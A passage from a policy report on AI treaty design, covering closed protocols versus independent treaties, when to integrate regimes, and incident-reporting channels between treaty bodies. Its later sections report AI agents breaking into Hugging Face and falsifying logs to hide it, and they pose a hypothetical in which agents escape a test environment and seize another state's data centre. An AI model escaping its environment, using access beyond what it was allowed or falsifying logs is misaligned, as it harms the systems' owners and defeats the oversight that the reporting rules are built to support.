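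The protection does not extend to the writing of a protocol. Under the ozone convention, the full conference adopts new protocols, so states that do not intend to join one can still influence its text. The weapons convention invites all states, including non-parties, to take full part in conferences on new protocols. Broad participation gives states outside a protocol some say over rules that may affect them, but it also gives opponents a chance to weaken the text.

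Attaching a protocol to a parent also brings in the parent's default rules, and some of them would not suit a small group:

- A protocol to the ozone convention needs eleven ratifications to enter into force, unless it sets a different number. The weapons convention requires twenty states for each protocol and makes no exception. A compute protocol with six members could never start under the second rule.
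- Two-thirds of an ozone protocol's parties can adopt an amendment, which then binds only those that accept it. Four of six compute states could lower the ceiling in this way, while the other two stayed at the old level.
- If the parties to an ozone dispute have not both accepted arbitration or the same court, the last resort is a conciliation commission that can only recommend a solution. The same procedure applies to protocols that do not replace it.

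Funding can also cause trouble, because the ozone conference adopts the financial provisions for its secretariat by consensus, so a single government can hold them up. The Montreal Protocol partly avoids this problem by charging the costs of its work, including those of the secretariat, only to its own parties.

### Two drafts of a compute agreement

The six compute states could use these clauses in either of two ways. If they wanted a closed protocol to the AI framework convention, the main terms might be:

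1. Any party to the framework convention may join. Any other state must join the framework convention first or on the same day.
2. The protocol enters into force when the six states named in it have ratified it, whatever number the framework normally requires.
3. Only the protocol's parties vote on its rules and budget, and only they pay for its work. A change to the ceiling needs the agreement of all of them.
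4. The framework's secretariat serves the protocol. Other framework parties may attend open sessions but not vote.
5. Between the protocol's parties, the protocol prevails over the framework. Towards all other framework parties, the framework applies in full.

As an independent treaty, the agreement could keep the same rules on voting and entry into force but change the rest:

1. Any state may join if it makes advanced chips or has a data centre above a stated size. It does not have to belong to the framework convention.
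2. The treaty has its own meeting of the members. The members may pay the framework's secretariat to do administrative work for them.
3. Nothing in the treaty reduces the duties that a member owes under the framework convention. If the two conflict, that member follows the framework convention, and the other members accept this.

The last term in each list produces different results when two rules conflict.

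| Question | Closed protocol | Independent treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Which states may join? | Framework parties, and outsiders that also join the framework | Any state with enough chip production or computing capacity |
| How many of the six can join as things stand? | Four | All six |
| Which rule prevails between two compute states in the framework? | The protocol | The framework |
| Which rule applies between a compute state and a state that is only in the framework? | The framework | The framework |
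| Which rule applies between a compute state in the framework and one outside it? | Cannot arise | The compute treaty, unless it would stop the first state from performing its framework duties |

The closed protocol would bring the six under the framework's general duties and give the other members a view of their work. But it could not take effect until the two outsiders had joined the framework. Either of them could therefore delay the ceiling because it objected to another part of the framework, such as a duty on human rights. Requiring only four ratifications would let the protocol take effect sooner, but the ceiling would not bind the two outsiders.

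The closed protocol also leaves state A's problem unsolved, because secrecy would prevail among the six but seventy-six other governments could still demand full reports. The independent treaty solves the legal conflict by letting A send those reports. The compute states may dislike that result even more, since the reports would give details of their largest training runs to governments that had accepted no limits in return.

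The best remedy is probably in the framework itself. Article 4 of the ozone convention requires any body that receives confidential information to combine it into totals before sharing it with all the parties. If the AI framework let its members report training runs as totals, A could report to B without revealing C's secrets, and neither draft would have a conflict to resolve. The framework's negotiators would have to think of this before the compute agreement existed, or their conference would have to change the form of the reports later.

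With a reporting rule of that kind, the independent treaty suits the compute agreement better, because two of the states whose participation matters most are outside the framework. The biological-risk agreement also has members outside the framework, so it too would need a form open to them. All fifty members of the testing-standards protocol already belong to the framework, so a closed protocol would exclude none of them and would spare them the cost of new institutions.

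## One integrated regime or several parallel ones

Drafters can attach almost any agreement to a framework treaty, but they must first decide whether two subjects belong in one integrated regime or in parallel ones. Political scientists have a theory about when states choose each, and proposals for AI treaties differ sharply on which to use.

### Spillovers and the decision to integrate

Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, ask when states prefer to integrate regimes and when to keep them apart. Their argument starts from the fact that states often disagree about how much each subject matters. One government may care mostly about the climate and another mostly about wildlife, so the two would write a joint treaty very differently.

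Johnson and Urpelainen's answer depends on spillovers, the effects that cooperation on one subject has on the aims states pursue in another. A spillover is positive if it helps states achieve those aims and negative if it gets in the way. They argue that only negative spillovers encourage states to integrate regimes, whereas the conventional view was that both kinds do. In their account, states integrate regimes to limit the harm that one does to another, but they can benefit from positive spillovers without integrating.

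Suppose, using invented numbers, that merging a climate treaty with a wildlife treaty does governments 2 units of harm, because talks become slower and the rules fit each subject less well. As in Gehring's example, the climate treaty pays for plantations of fast-growing trees, which here do 4 units of harm to wildlife. A joint treaty could reduce that harm to 1 unit by paying only for mixed forest. The merger would then prevent 3 units of harm and cause 2, so it would be worthwhile. Now suppose the climate treaty instead pays governments to leave old forests standing, which does wildlife 4 units of good. The states that care about wildlife receive this benefit with or without a merger. Merging would still do 2 units of harm, so it would be worthwhile only if it produced more than 2 units of further benefit.

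Merging the treaties might sometimes help. The members of the climate treaty decide how much old forest to protect without counting the benefit to wildlife, so they will probably protect too little. States that care about wildlife could offer to pay them to protect more, and a joint treaty would be an obvious place to make that deal. The argument against merging is strongest when the full benefit would arrive without a deal.

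Negative spillovers do not guarantee integration either. A government that cares little about wildlife loses little when a climate treaty harms wildlife, and it may prefer talks without wildlife officials. The states that bear the harm have to offer that government something in return for agreeing to integration.

To test the theory, Johnson and Urpelainen examined how far states have integrated or separated environmental regimes. Most environmental treaty systems are separate, as Gehring's count of more than 200 shows. The theory would predict this if most spillovers between them were positive or small, but they would also stay separate if governments found mergers too much trouble.

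A later episode suggests that states can also deal with negative spillovers by amending one treaty. Many manufacturers replaced ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The ozone treaties were therefore making the aims of the climate treaties harder to reach. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to phase down hydrofluorocarbons and left the two treaty systems separate. States don't need a merger if changing one rule in one treaty removes the harm. Integration makes more sense when two subjects keep interfering with each other in ways that negotiators cannot list in advance.

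### Applying the theory to AI subjects

Johnson and Urpelainen tested their theory on environmental regimes, so applying it to AI is an inference. The theory still helps to sort out which agreements in the running example belong together.

Compute limits and benefit-sharing are the best candidates for integration. Benefit-sharing here means giving poorer countries access to AI models, to chips or to the income that AI produces. A ceiling on training runs would hold back some of the models those countries hope to use, and sending advanced chips to dozens of countries would give inspectors many more buildings to check. If separate bodies handled the two subjects, a development fund might promise chips that the compute agreement did not allow. Negotiators working on both could agree, for example, to place the shared chips only in data centres that inspectors already visit. They would face similar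 decisions every time chips or training methods changed, so a single amendment would not be enough.

Testing standards and incident reports have the opposite relationship. Testers learn from accident reports what their tests missed, and common tests help investigators describe what went wrong. Members of each agreement therefore gain from the other even if they never meet. The theory gives no reason to merge the two agreements, and if they stay separate, a dispute over how to test for a dangerous capability would not stop governments from reporting accidents. Members may not get the full benefit, though, because a government could satisfy a reporting duty with a short notice, while a tester would want the model's settings and the full sequence of events. A common reporting form would probably solve this with much less effort than a joint treaty.

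Access to AI models and protection against biological misuse are harder to handle in separate agreements. Developers can share a model's benefits cheaply by publishing its weights, which lets anyone run it. But nobody can recall a published model if it later turns out to help users make pathogens. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express (2026), points out that Chinese models released this way already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. Governments there may value the free models more than they fear misuse. A biological-risk agreement that restricted publication would have to offer them another form of access, so the talks would also have to cover benefit-sharing.

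Compute limits currently seem to support biological safeguards, because a limit on training would also limit how many models can give expert help with pathogens. But this spillover could become harmful if the next models turned out to be much better at designing vaccines than at helping attackers, because the limit would hinder protection against disease. States that had kept the agreements separate because they expected only beneficial spillovers would then have a reason to bring them together.

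### The case for one regime

Villalobos and Maas describe what could happen without a common framework. The United States and its allies might conclude a treaty on the safety of AI models, with duties light enough to preserve their technical lead. Countries that felt excluded, perhaps organised by China, might respond with their own treaty, with strong duties on benefit-sharing and strict measures against risk. The two sets of rules could conflict. Governments could also try forum shopping, taking a question to whichever body is most likely to give the answer they want. A framework could cover both safety and benefits in general terms from the start and leave the details to protocols.

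A single regime also makes trades across subjects easier. A country with no large AI companies gains little from a testing agreement alone, but it might accept common tests in return for access to models. In separate talks, different officials handle each subject and nobody has the authority to make that exchange. Weaker states benefit in another way too. The legal scholar Timothy Meyer, cited by Villalobos and Maas, notes that a framework limits how freely states can choose their negotiating partners issue by issue. A government that joins early knows that the others cannot easily leave it out of later talks.

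Consistent rules matter more for AI than for many technologies because the same model can write software, answer medical questions and assist a weapons programme. A developer subject to three agreements might have to apply three definitions of a large model. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* (2026) reports the International Chamber of Commerce's warning that differing national AI standards are already raising the cost of doing business. Separate treaties could add to those differences unless they use the same definitions.

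Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Fragmentation and the Future*, looked to the history of environmental, trade and security regimes for lessons on centralising AI governance. They count efficiency and political power as advantages of a central institution. A government with a small diplomatic service, for instance, can follow one body much more easily than five. They are less sure about forum shopping, which a central body may deter but which states can also use to get around an institution that has stopped working.

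Villalobos and Maas add that governments know little about what future AI systems will be able to do, and that by the time they know more, the technology may be too widespread to control easily. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. A framework lets states begin now and write detailed rules when they have better evidence, whereas a single detailed treaty could lock in outdated rules for decades because treaties are so hard to amend. This is a good argument against treaties that cannot be revised, but a weaker one against parallel regimes that have their own conferences.

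### The case for several regimes

The main practical argument for parallel regimes is that they can be updated faster. Many proposals rely on a computing threshold, which needs frequent revision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several of them. Miotti and Wasil want parties to meet at least once a year to review the limit, and Heim and Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. Six governments with technical staff could perhaps keep to that schedule, but a conference of eighty with benefit-sharing and human rights on the same agenda almost certainly could not.

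A small agreement on one subject can also demand more of its members. Cihon, Maas and Kemp write that demanding rules are hard to combine with wide participation, because each additional government may want an exception. Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that some governments treat a framework convention's general duties as the most they need to do, although the drafters intended them as a minimum. The treaties on weapons of mass destruction regulate narrower subjects in more detail and tend to have stronger means of implementation.

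Separate agreements are also less likely to fail together. If several subjects share a budget that the parties adopt by consensus, a quarrel about military AI could leave the testing programme without money. Cihon, Maas and Kemp warn that a central institution may be slow and brittle, and that an inadequate structure that states cannot replace could be worse than fragmentation. They still think a well-designed central regime for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial. The spillover theory offers one way to decide which issues belong in that set.

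In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2011) argue that a regime complex can govern the climate better than any politically feasible comprehensive regime, provided it meets certain standards. This is because governments differ widely in their interest in cutting emissions and their ability to do so, and separate regimes can adapt to those differences. But Keohane and Victor saw little reason to expect the regime complex then emerging to cut emissions fast enough.

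Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI governance to develop in a similar way, through several institutions with different functions. Events in September 2026 support that forecast. According to The Indian Express, the American president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any centralised international control of AI. Governments that did want new arrangements asked for different ones. Regroup Playbook lists their proposals at that month's General Assembly:

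- Türkiye proposed a UN convention and Singapore a framework convention.
- Germany and Singapore wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting.
- Austria wanted an instrument on autonomous weapons.
- The United Kingdom favoured global principles.

Rival powers can back separate forums and still endorse the same norms, as the UN's talks on cybersecurity show. The Indian Express recounts that an expert group, which first met in 2004, produced eleven voluntary norms in 2015, including one that states should not attack critical infrastructure. After the group deadlocked in 2016–17, the General Assembly created two forums. Russia sponsored one that was open to all UN members, and the United States backed a new expert group. Villalobos and Maas fear this kind of division for AI, but in 2021 both UN forums reaffirmed the same eleven norms.

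Rival forums therefore don't always produce competing rules. But consistency was easy in the cyber case, because governments had agreed on the norms before the split and, since the norms are voluntary, neither side gave up much by repeating them. A limit on computing power would affect the balance between the United States and China, so each would have a much stronger reason to write its own version.

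### How long protocols have taken

Under the framework method, the useful rules may arrive too late. Villalobos and Maas measure the wait from a convention's entry into force to that of the later treaty. They count two long waits in biodiversity, as well as the waits for the ozone and climate treaties.

| Framework convention | Later treaty | In force | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone convention (in force 1988) | Montreal Protocol | 1989 | About 4 months |
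| Convention on Biological Diversity (1993) | Cartagena Protocol, on genetically modified organisms | 2003 | 10 years |
| Convention on Biological Diversity (1993) | Nagoya Protocol, on sharing the benefits of genetic resources | 2014 | 21 years |
| UNFCCC (1994) | Kyoto Protocol | 2005 | 11 years |
| UNFCCC (1994) | Paris Agreement | 2016 | 22 years |

The four-month interval between the ozone convention's entry into force and the Montreal Protocol's makes the ozone treaties look faster than they were. Governments adopted the protocol in September 1987, a year before the convention entered into force, so the interval leaves out the negotiations. Measured from the convention's adoption in 1985, the protocol took nearly four years to enter into force. The Kyoto Protocol took almost thirteen years from the adoption of the climate convention. By this measure, the ozone protocol was about three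 times as fast as Kyoto, rather than thirty times.

The longer intervals combine several kinds of delay. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, less than four years after the UNFCCC entered into force, and then waited more than seven years for enough ratifications. To enter into force, the protocol needed ratification by developed countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, and the United States refused to join. Much of the delay came from this rule and the US refusal. The intervals for Paris and Nagoya don't measure the wait for a first protocol, because Kyoto and Cartagena came first.

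Even with better measurements, these cases could not show that the framework form causes delay. Governments tend to choose a framework when they cannot agree on specific duties. Villalobos and Maas report Matz-Lück's point that the need for a framework is a sign of political stalemate, and that this stalemate makes any detailed protocol slow to negotiate. Disagreement may therefore explain both the choice of a framework and the long wait afterwards. If the same governments had tried to write a detailed climate treaty in 1992, they might have taken just as long or failed.

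The problems were also very different. A fairly small number of companies produced ozone-depleting chemicals, and substitutes were becoming available, whereas cutting greenhouse gases affects energy, transport and farming in every country. Detailed treaties that stand alone can be slow as well. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. A fair test would compare frameworks with stand-alone treaties on similar subjects and among similar states, and three environmental conventions are too few for that.

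The figures show that a framework does not guarantee a quick protocol. Governments that sign an AI framework expecting binding limits within a year or two are taking a considerable risk. Experience with ozone suggests that they should negotiate the first protocol before the framework enters into force.

### What the proposals put into the first treaty

Proposals for AI treaties differ most in how much governments would settle at the start. Villalobos and Maas's hybrid would have them agree a few prohibitions immediately. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes a broader framework that would leave nearly all the detail to protocols. Scholefield and her co-authors propose a narrower Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The most demanding text is *An International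 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks.

| Proposal | In the first treaty | Left for later | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
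| Villalobos and Maas | General duties on most AI subjects; detailed prohibitions where states already agree | Protocols that the parties must negotiate | All states, as far as possible |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Aims, principles and a process for choosing protocols | Up to nine protocols, with public safety first | For the safety protocol, a core group at first and eventually all states |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A compute threshold, audits above it and a power to pause development | Adjustments as research improves | States whose safety institutes form the supervising network |
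| Scher and colleagues | Limits on training and research, chip tracking and export controls | Changes to the thresholds | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible |

The nine possible protocols in the Canadian plan fall into three groups. Access to AI, global public goods and benefit-sharing concern the technology's benefits. Public safety, concentration of power, manipulation and military use concern its risks. The last two protocols would cover legitimate decision-making and a global discussion about the future of AI.

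The public-safety protocol would do most of the regulating. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest dividing AI systems into four tiers. Low-risk systems would need no international regulation, and developers of higher-risk ones would need licences based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and the most dangerous would stay banned until adequate safety measures existed. The protocol could have its own political council, scientific commission, supervisory agency, laboratory and procedure for settling disputes. It would therefore be a complete regime, with a more extensive institutional structure than its parent convention, and could function even if the other eight protocols were never adopted.

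Villalobos and Maas's hybrid depends on how much states already agree. They cite UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and growing support for banning some systems. Possible bans, they suggest, could cover highly advanced systems that could plan over long periods, might be misaligned (pursue aims their developers did not intend) or would be very easy to misuse. But agreement on a phrase in a resolution is much weaker than agreement on a ban. Companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so governments would immediately argue about which ones the ban covered. If they could not settle that, the hybrid would become an ordinary framework that leaves the difficult parts for later.

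Negotiators would face the same problem with numerical limits. Proposals measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The review by Scholefield and colleagues lists proposed thresholds for international regulation ranging from 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10²⁵ (the campaign group PauseAI), a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU's AI Act also uses 10²⁵ as the point at which a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk.

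The consequences of crossing a threshold differ just as much. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, developers above the threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. Their ban would cover training runs smaller than those behind some models that already existed in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A government might accept 10²⁴ FLOP as a trigger for audits but reject it as the threshold for a ban.

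Even a tightly unified plan may need more than one document. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats its numbers as best guesses and suggests that the final treaty might leave them out. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is a precedent, since each country settled inspection details separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An AI treaty could put its basic duties in one text and its thresholds in another that fewer governments have to approve.

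The designs also differ in how many governments have a say over changes. Scher and colleagues would give control to an executive council that starts with the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* presents the draft as an agreement between those two countries, but the plan depends on much wider membership. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Other countries therefore have to accept the limits, but the two leading powers share control with as few governments as possible to keep the agreement easy to revise.

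That would be efficient, but it conflicts with one of the main aims of the Canadian plan. Cass-Beggs and colleagues object that a handful of AI companies are making choices that affect people everywhere, and they want a more legitimate way to make them. A council of two governments would only partly answer that objection. The other members could reasonably ask for a vote, or at least for a right to propose changes. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would spread authority more widely, through a network of national safety institutes that could pause development. The existing network of institutes has no such power. To give it that power, each government would have to let other countries' experts help decide when its own companies must stop.

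A bilateral agreement would be easier to reach if restraint suited both leading powers anyway. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (November 2026), Martin and Kelly use game theory, the study of choices in which each side's best option depends on what the other does, to argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, from the same month, they add that governments can constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. If they are right about the incentives, a narrow agreement between the two countries could stand without concessions on other subjects. If each country would rather race ahead whatever the other does, negotiators would have to offer benefits on other subjects, which would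 broaden the agreement.

Separate institutions can also achieve some coherence by using the same measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes national regulation tied to compute, an international agency to harmonise and monitor it, an agreement to control the spread of advanced chips, and a partnership between the United States and its allies. All four would rely on compute, so their rules could fit together without a single treaty. But if developers learned to build dangerous models with much less compute, all four would have the same gap.

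The opinion article in The Indian Express recommends a similar mixture of national law and international agreements, with mandatory incident reports, capability thresholds that trigger tests, and a scientific body. It would limit compute-based verification to the most capable systems. Most states could then take part in reporting without accepting inspections of their data centres. The arrangement still needs China, as the article notes, because an agreement covering only Western developers would leave out China's widely used open models.

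Compute limits and benefit-sharing are the pair with the strongest case for integration, and MIRI's plan for them is closer to the spillover theory than the Canadian one. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current AI applications and might offer other countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a reason to join, so the same agreement would cover the restriction and at least part of the compensation. Cass-Beggs and colleagues place public safety and benefit-sharing in separate protocols, so a state could accept the benefits and refuse the limits unless the convention said otherwise. Drafters could prevent this with a joining rule like the one in the conventional weapons treaty, but the rule would have to name the two protocols that a state must accept together instead of letting it choose any two.

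## Reporting channels between agreements

Officials working under one agreement will learn things that officials under another need to know, whether states build one regime or several. A reporting channel is the defined route that carries this information from a company, government or inspector to a treaty body, and from one treaty body to another. Drafters have to decide who sends what, who may read it, who judges it and what the judgement can lead to.

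### Four kinds of report

| Kind | Who writes it | When | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic compliance report | The government whose conduct is in question | At fixed intervals | Showing what the government has done to carry out the treaty |
| Urgent incident notice | The government of the country where the incident began, usually relying on a company | Within hours or days | Letting other states protect themselves and tell an accident from an attack |
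| Inspectors' finding | Staff of a treaty body or of another member state | After a visit or other check | Supplying evidence of compliance or breach |
| Scientific assessment | Independent experts | Every year or every few years | Showing whether the rules still fit the facts |

A channel designed for one kind of report usually works badly for the others. A two-year reporting cycle is too slow to help during a cyberattack, and a government will hesitate to send a warning if the recipients may treat it as an admission of fault.

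Periodic reports depend on the honesty of the government that writes them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Biological Weapons Convention relied on national commitments and voluntary exchanges of information, with no formal inspections. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons in secret, and defectors exposed the programme. Reports are more useful when governments mean to comply, because they show which governments still lack a law or the staff to apply it.

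Urgent notices have Cold War precedents. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, Christian Ruhl suggests using the 1971 agreement and the 1963 hotline as models for AI, partly because governments could copy them without first settling disputes over chip exports.

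Inspectors' findings can go to a closed commission or to a wider political body. The START treaties, which reduced American and Russian nuclear arsenals, used joint commissions that decided by consensus, and the proceedings under START I were confidential. According to Wasil and colleagues, the two countries resolved their START I disputes through its commission and ordinary diplomacy. The later New START treaty had a similar commission but no higher body that the United States could turn to. Russia attended no commission meetings after October 2021, halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

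Scientific assessments evaluate the rules rather than individual states. The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to reassess their controls at least every four years in light of expert findings, so each assessment goes to a meeting that can act on it. The UN's scientific panel on AI has no equivalent arrangement. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), the panel said the incident had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards, but no government had a treaty duty to respond.

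### The nuclear route and the case of Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the best-known route from an inspector to an enforcing body:

1. Inspectors report to the director general, who heads the agency. The details of what they saw at a site normally stay confidential.
2. The director general reports to the Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22 for two years.
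3. The Board decides whether the state has broken its obligations. If so, it calls on the state to put matters right and reports the breach to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.
4. The Security Council can demand action, impose sanctions, authorise force or do nothing. If it imposes sanctions, each UN member has to apply them and report back.

The agency can withdraw its own technical help from a state, but it cannot impose sanctions.

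The Iranian case began outside this route, when an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. As Wasil and colleagues recount, IAEA inspectors then investigated and found that Iran had violated its obligations. Britain, France and Germany tried to negotiate, and Iran suspended some of its work for a time. In September 2005 the Board formally found Iran in non-compliance. Under the agency's statute, the Board "shall report" such a finding to the Security Council, but the Board left the date open to give diplomacy more time.

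On 4 February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council called on Iran in March to suspend uranium enrichment, made suspension a legal requirement in July, and imposed its first sanctions in December, more than four years after the secret work became public.

In Iran's case, reporting by the International Atomic Energy Agency gave governments with very different interests a common account of the facts, and both Russia and China voted to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. Sanctions and negotiations led to the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. But governments still made the important choices on political grounds, including when to refer Iran and how hard to press it. The United States left the deal in 2018 because it wanted tighter and broader limits, although the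 agency still found that Iran was complying.

The same route achieved much less with North Korea. The Board reported it to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, days after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb.

An AI treaty that copied the whole route would have a further problem at the last step, because either the United States or China could veto any Security Council measure against itself, which Iran could not do. The early steps are easier to copy. Inspectors could report to a board that includes both the leading AI states and elected members, and the board could publish a finding even if no stronger body would act on it.

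### Reporting channels for AI

The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. Article 24 requires each party to report to the conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports must explain how the party has applied the convention to public authorities and private companies, in a format the conference decides. If the convention entered into force in spring 2027, the first reports might not arrive until spring 2029. The conference could respond only with non-binding recommendations.

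Each party must also have an independent national mechanism to oversee compliance. Article 26 does not require this body to send its findings to the conference, and the convention's follow-up chapter does not require parties to report incidents. If a public hospital's AI system harmed patients, the other parties might not be officially informed unless the government chose to tell them under the looser duty to exchange information.

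The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023 through its Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the code. Developers answer a common set of questions on subjects such as risk assessment and security, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round. In a review of their answers published in September 2025, the OECD found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly in assessing risks to society.

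This makes companies easier to compare, but participation is voluntary, and the framework has no inspectors to check the answers. The framework is also a poor way to learn about an emergency, because its questions cover a company's general practices.

The planned channel between the United States and China is meant for urgent notices. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his government had proposed notices of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Both governments confirmed the channel after their presidents met later that week, but the passages from their statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

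On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff the channel on each side.

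Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without a text, officials have no agreed duty to report on.

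Even a well-defined channel between the US and Chinese governments would depend on what companies tell them. Paul Triolo, a specialist on China and technology policy interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government first needs a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

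According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, neither the United States nor China has the whole system yet. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, although some states have passed their own laws. Federal bills have stalled, and the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies neither requires them to notify regulators nor sets a deadline. China's government has broad authority over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. Many of the people with the most technical experience work in private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models.

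Governments may also ignore a channel when it is most needed. Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. A duty to acknowledge written notices within a few hours would not force anyone to cooperate, but it would make a refusal clear.

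### A serious incident at a data centre

Suppose a company in State A is training a large model at a data centre covered by the compute agreement from the running example. State A also belongs to the AI framework convention and the biological-risk agreement. Agents running on the model escape from their test environment, break into a data centre in State C and use its chips for nine hours before engineers stop them. State C belongs to the compute agreement but not to the framework. The company then discovers that the model's training data included material on dangerous pathogens.

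The compute agreement could define a serious incident as any event at a declared data centre in which an AI system does at least one of the following:

- gains unauthorised access to computers outside the developer's control;
- keeps running for more than an hour after its operators try to stop it.

The agents' break-in meets this threshold regardless of the harm it caused. This matters because investigators may need weeks to establish the damage, while State C needs to secure its computers immediately. An escape attempt that the company's safeguards blocked would fall below the threshold, and State A would include it in its next annual report.

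The company would have 24 hours from discovering the incident to tell its national authority, which would have another 24 hours to notify State C and the compute agreement's secretariat. This first notice would cover only where and when the incident occurred, what the system did, and whether the incident was still going on. A full report would follow within 15 days of discovery, and a public summary within 30. These deadlines are illustrative, but the agreement would need to set similar ones.

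| Step | What the sender provides | Who may see it | Who judges it | What it can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company to State A's authority | First notice, then logs and test records | Authorised officials | The authority | An order to stop the training run |
| State A's authority to the compute body | First notice, then a full report with a confidential annex | The six members; only named specialists see the annex | Technical staff, then the members | An inspection, or a finding that State A broke the agreement |
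| Compute body to the biological-risk body | A notice about the model and the pathogen data, without details of the chips | The sixty members | That body's experts | A warning to look for copies of the model |
| Compute body to the framework conference | The public summary | Everyone | The eighty parties | Questions to State A or a general recommendation |
| Compute body to an enforcing body, if the agreement names one | A finding of breach and the evidence for it | That body's members | Those members, by vote | Whatever measures its mandate allows |

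The confidential annex would describe the weaknesses that the agents exploited, the model's settings and the company's security arrangements. It should also include records from State C's data centre, because the company's logs may be unreliable. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Two named specialists from each of the six states could read the annex at the secretariat but not take copies.

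The public summary would give the date, the countries involved, the type of incident, any known harm and the changes the company had made. It would leave out anything that could help someone repeat the attack. The biological-risk body would need more detail because its members have to know which model to look for, so the two agreements must authorise the exchange of that detail in advance.

State A would be in breach of the compute agreement if it had hidden the data centre, allowed training above the ceiling or missed the reporting deadline, but the incident alone would not be a breach. The agreement should not penalise a government merely for reporting an accident, because the next government would then have a reason to keep quiet. State A should not have a vote when the members decide whether it broke the agreement, since under a consensus rule it could block any finding against itself.

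### Duplication, definitions, secrecy and inaction

A state might have to report the same incident under several agreements, each with its own form and deadline. Companies in the United States will soon have a similar problem, because California gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and from January 2027 New York will require notice within 72 hours. Duplicate reports take up staff time, and if the treaty bodies pool their figures, they may count one incident several times.

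A single national office could solve much of this by filing one report under one reference number. Each treaty body would receive the parts it has a right to see, and the bodies could tell from the number that all the parts concerned the same event. But the office could also suppress a report completely. To prevent that, the company could send its first notice to the compute secretariat and its own government at the same time.

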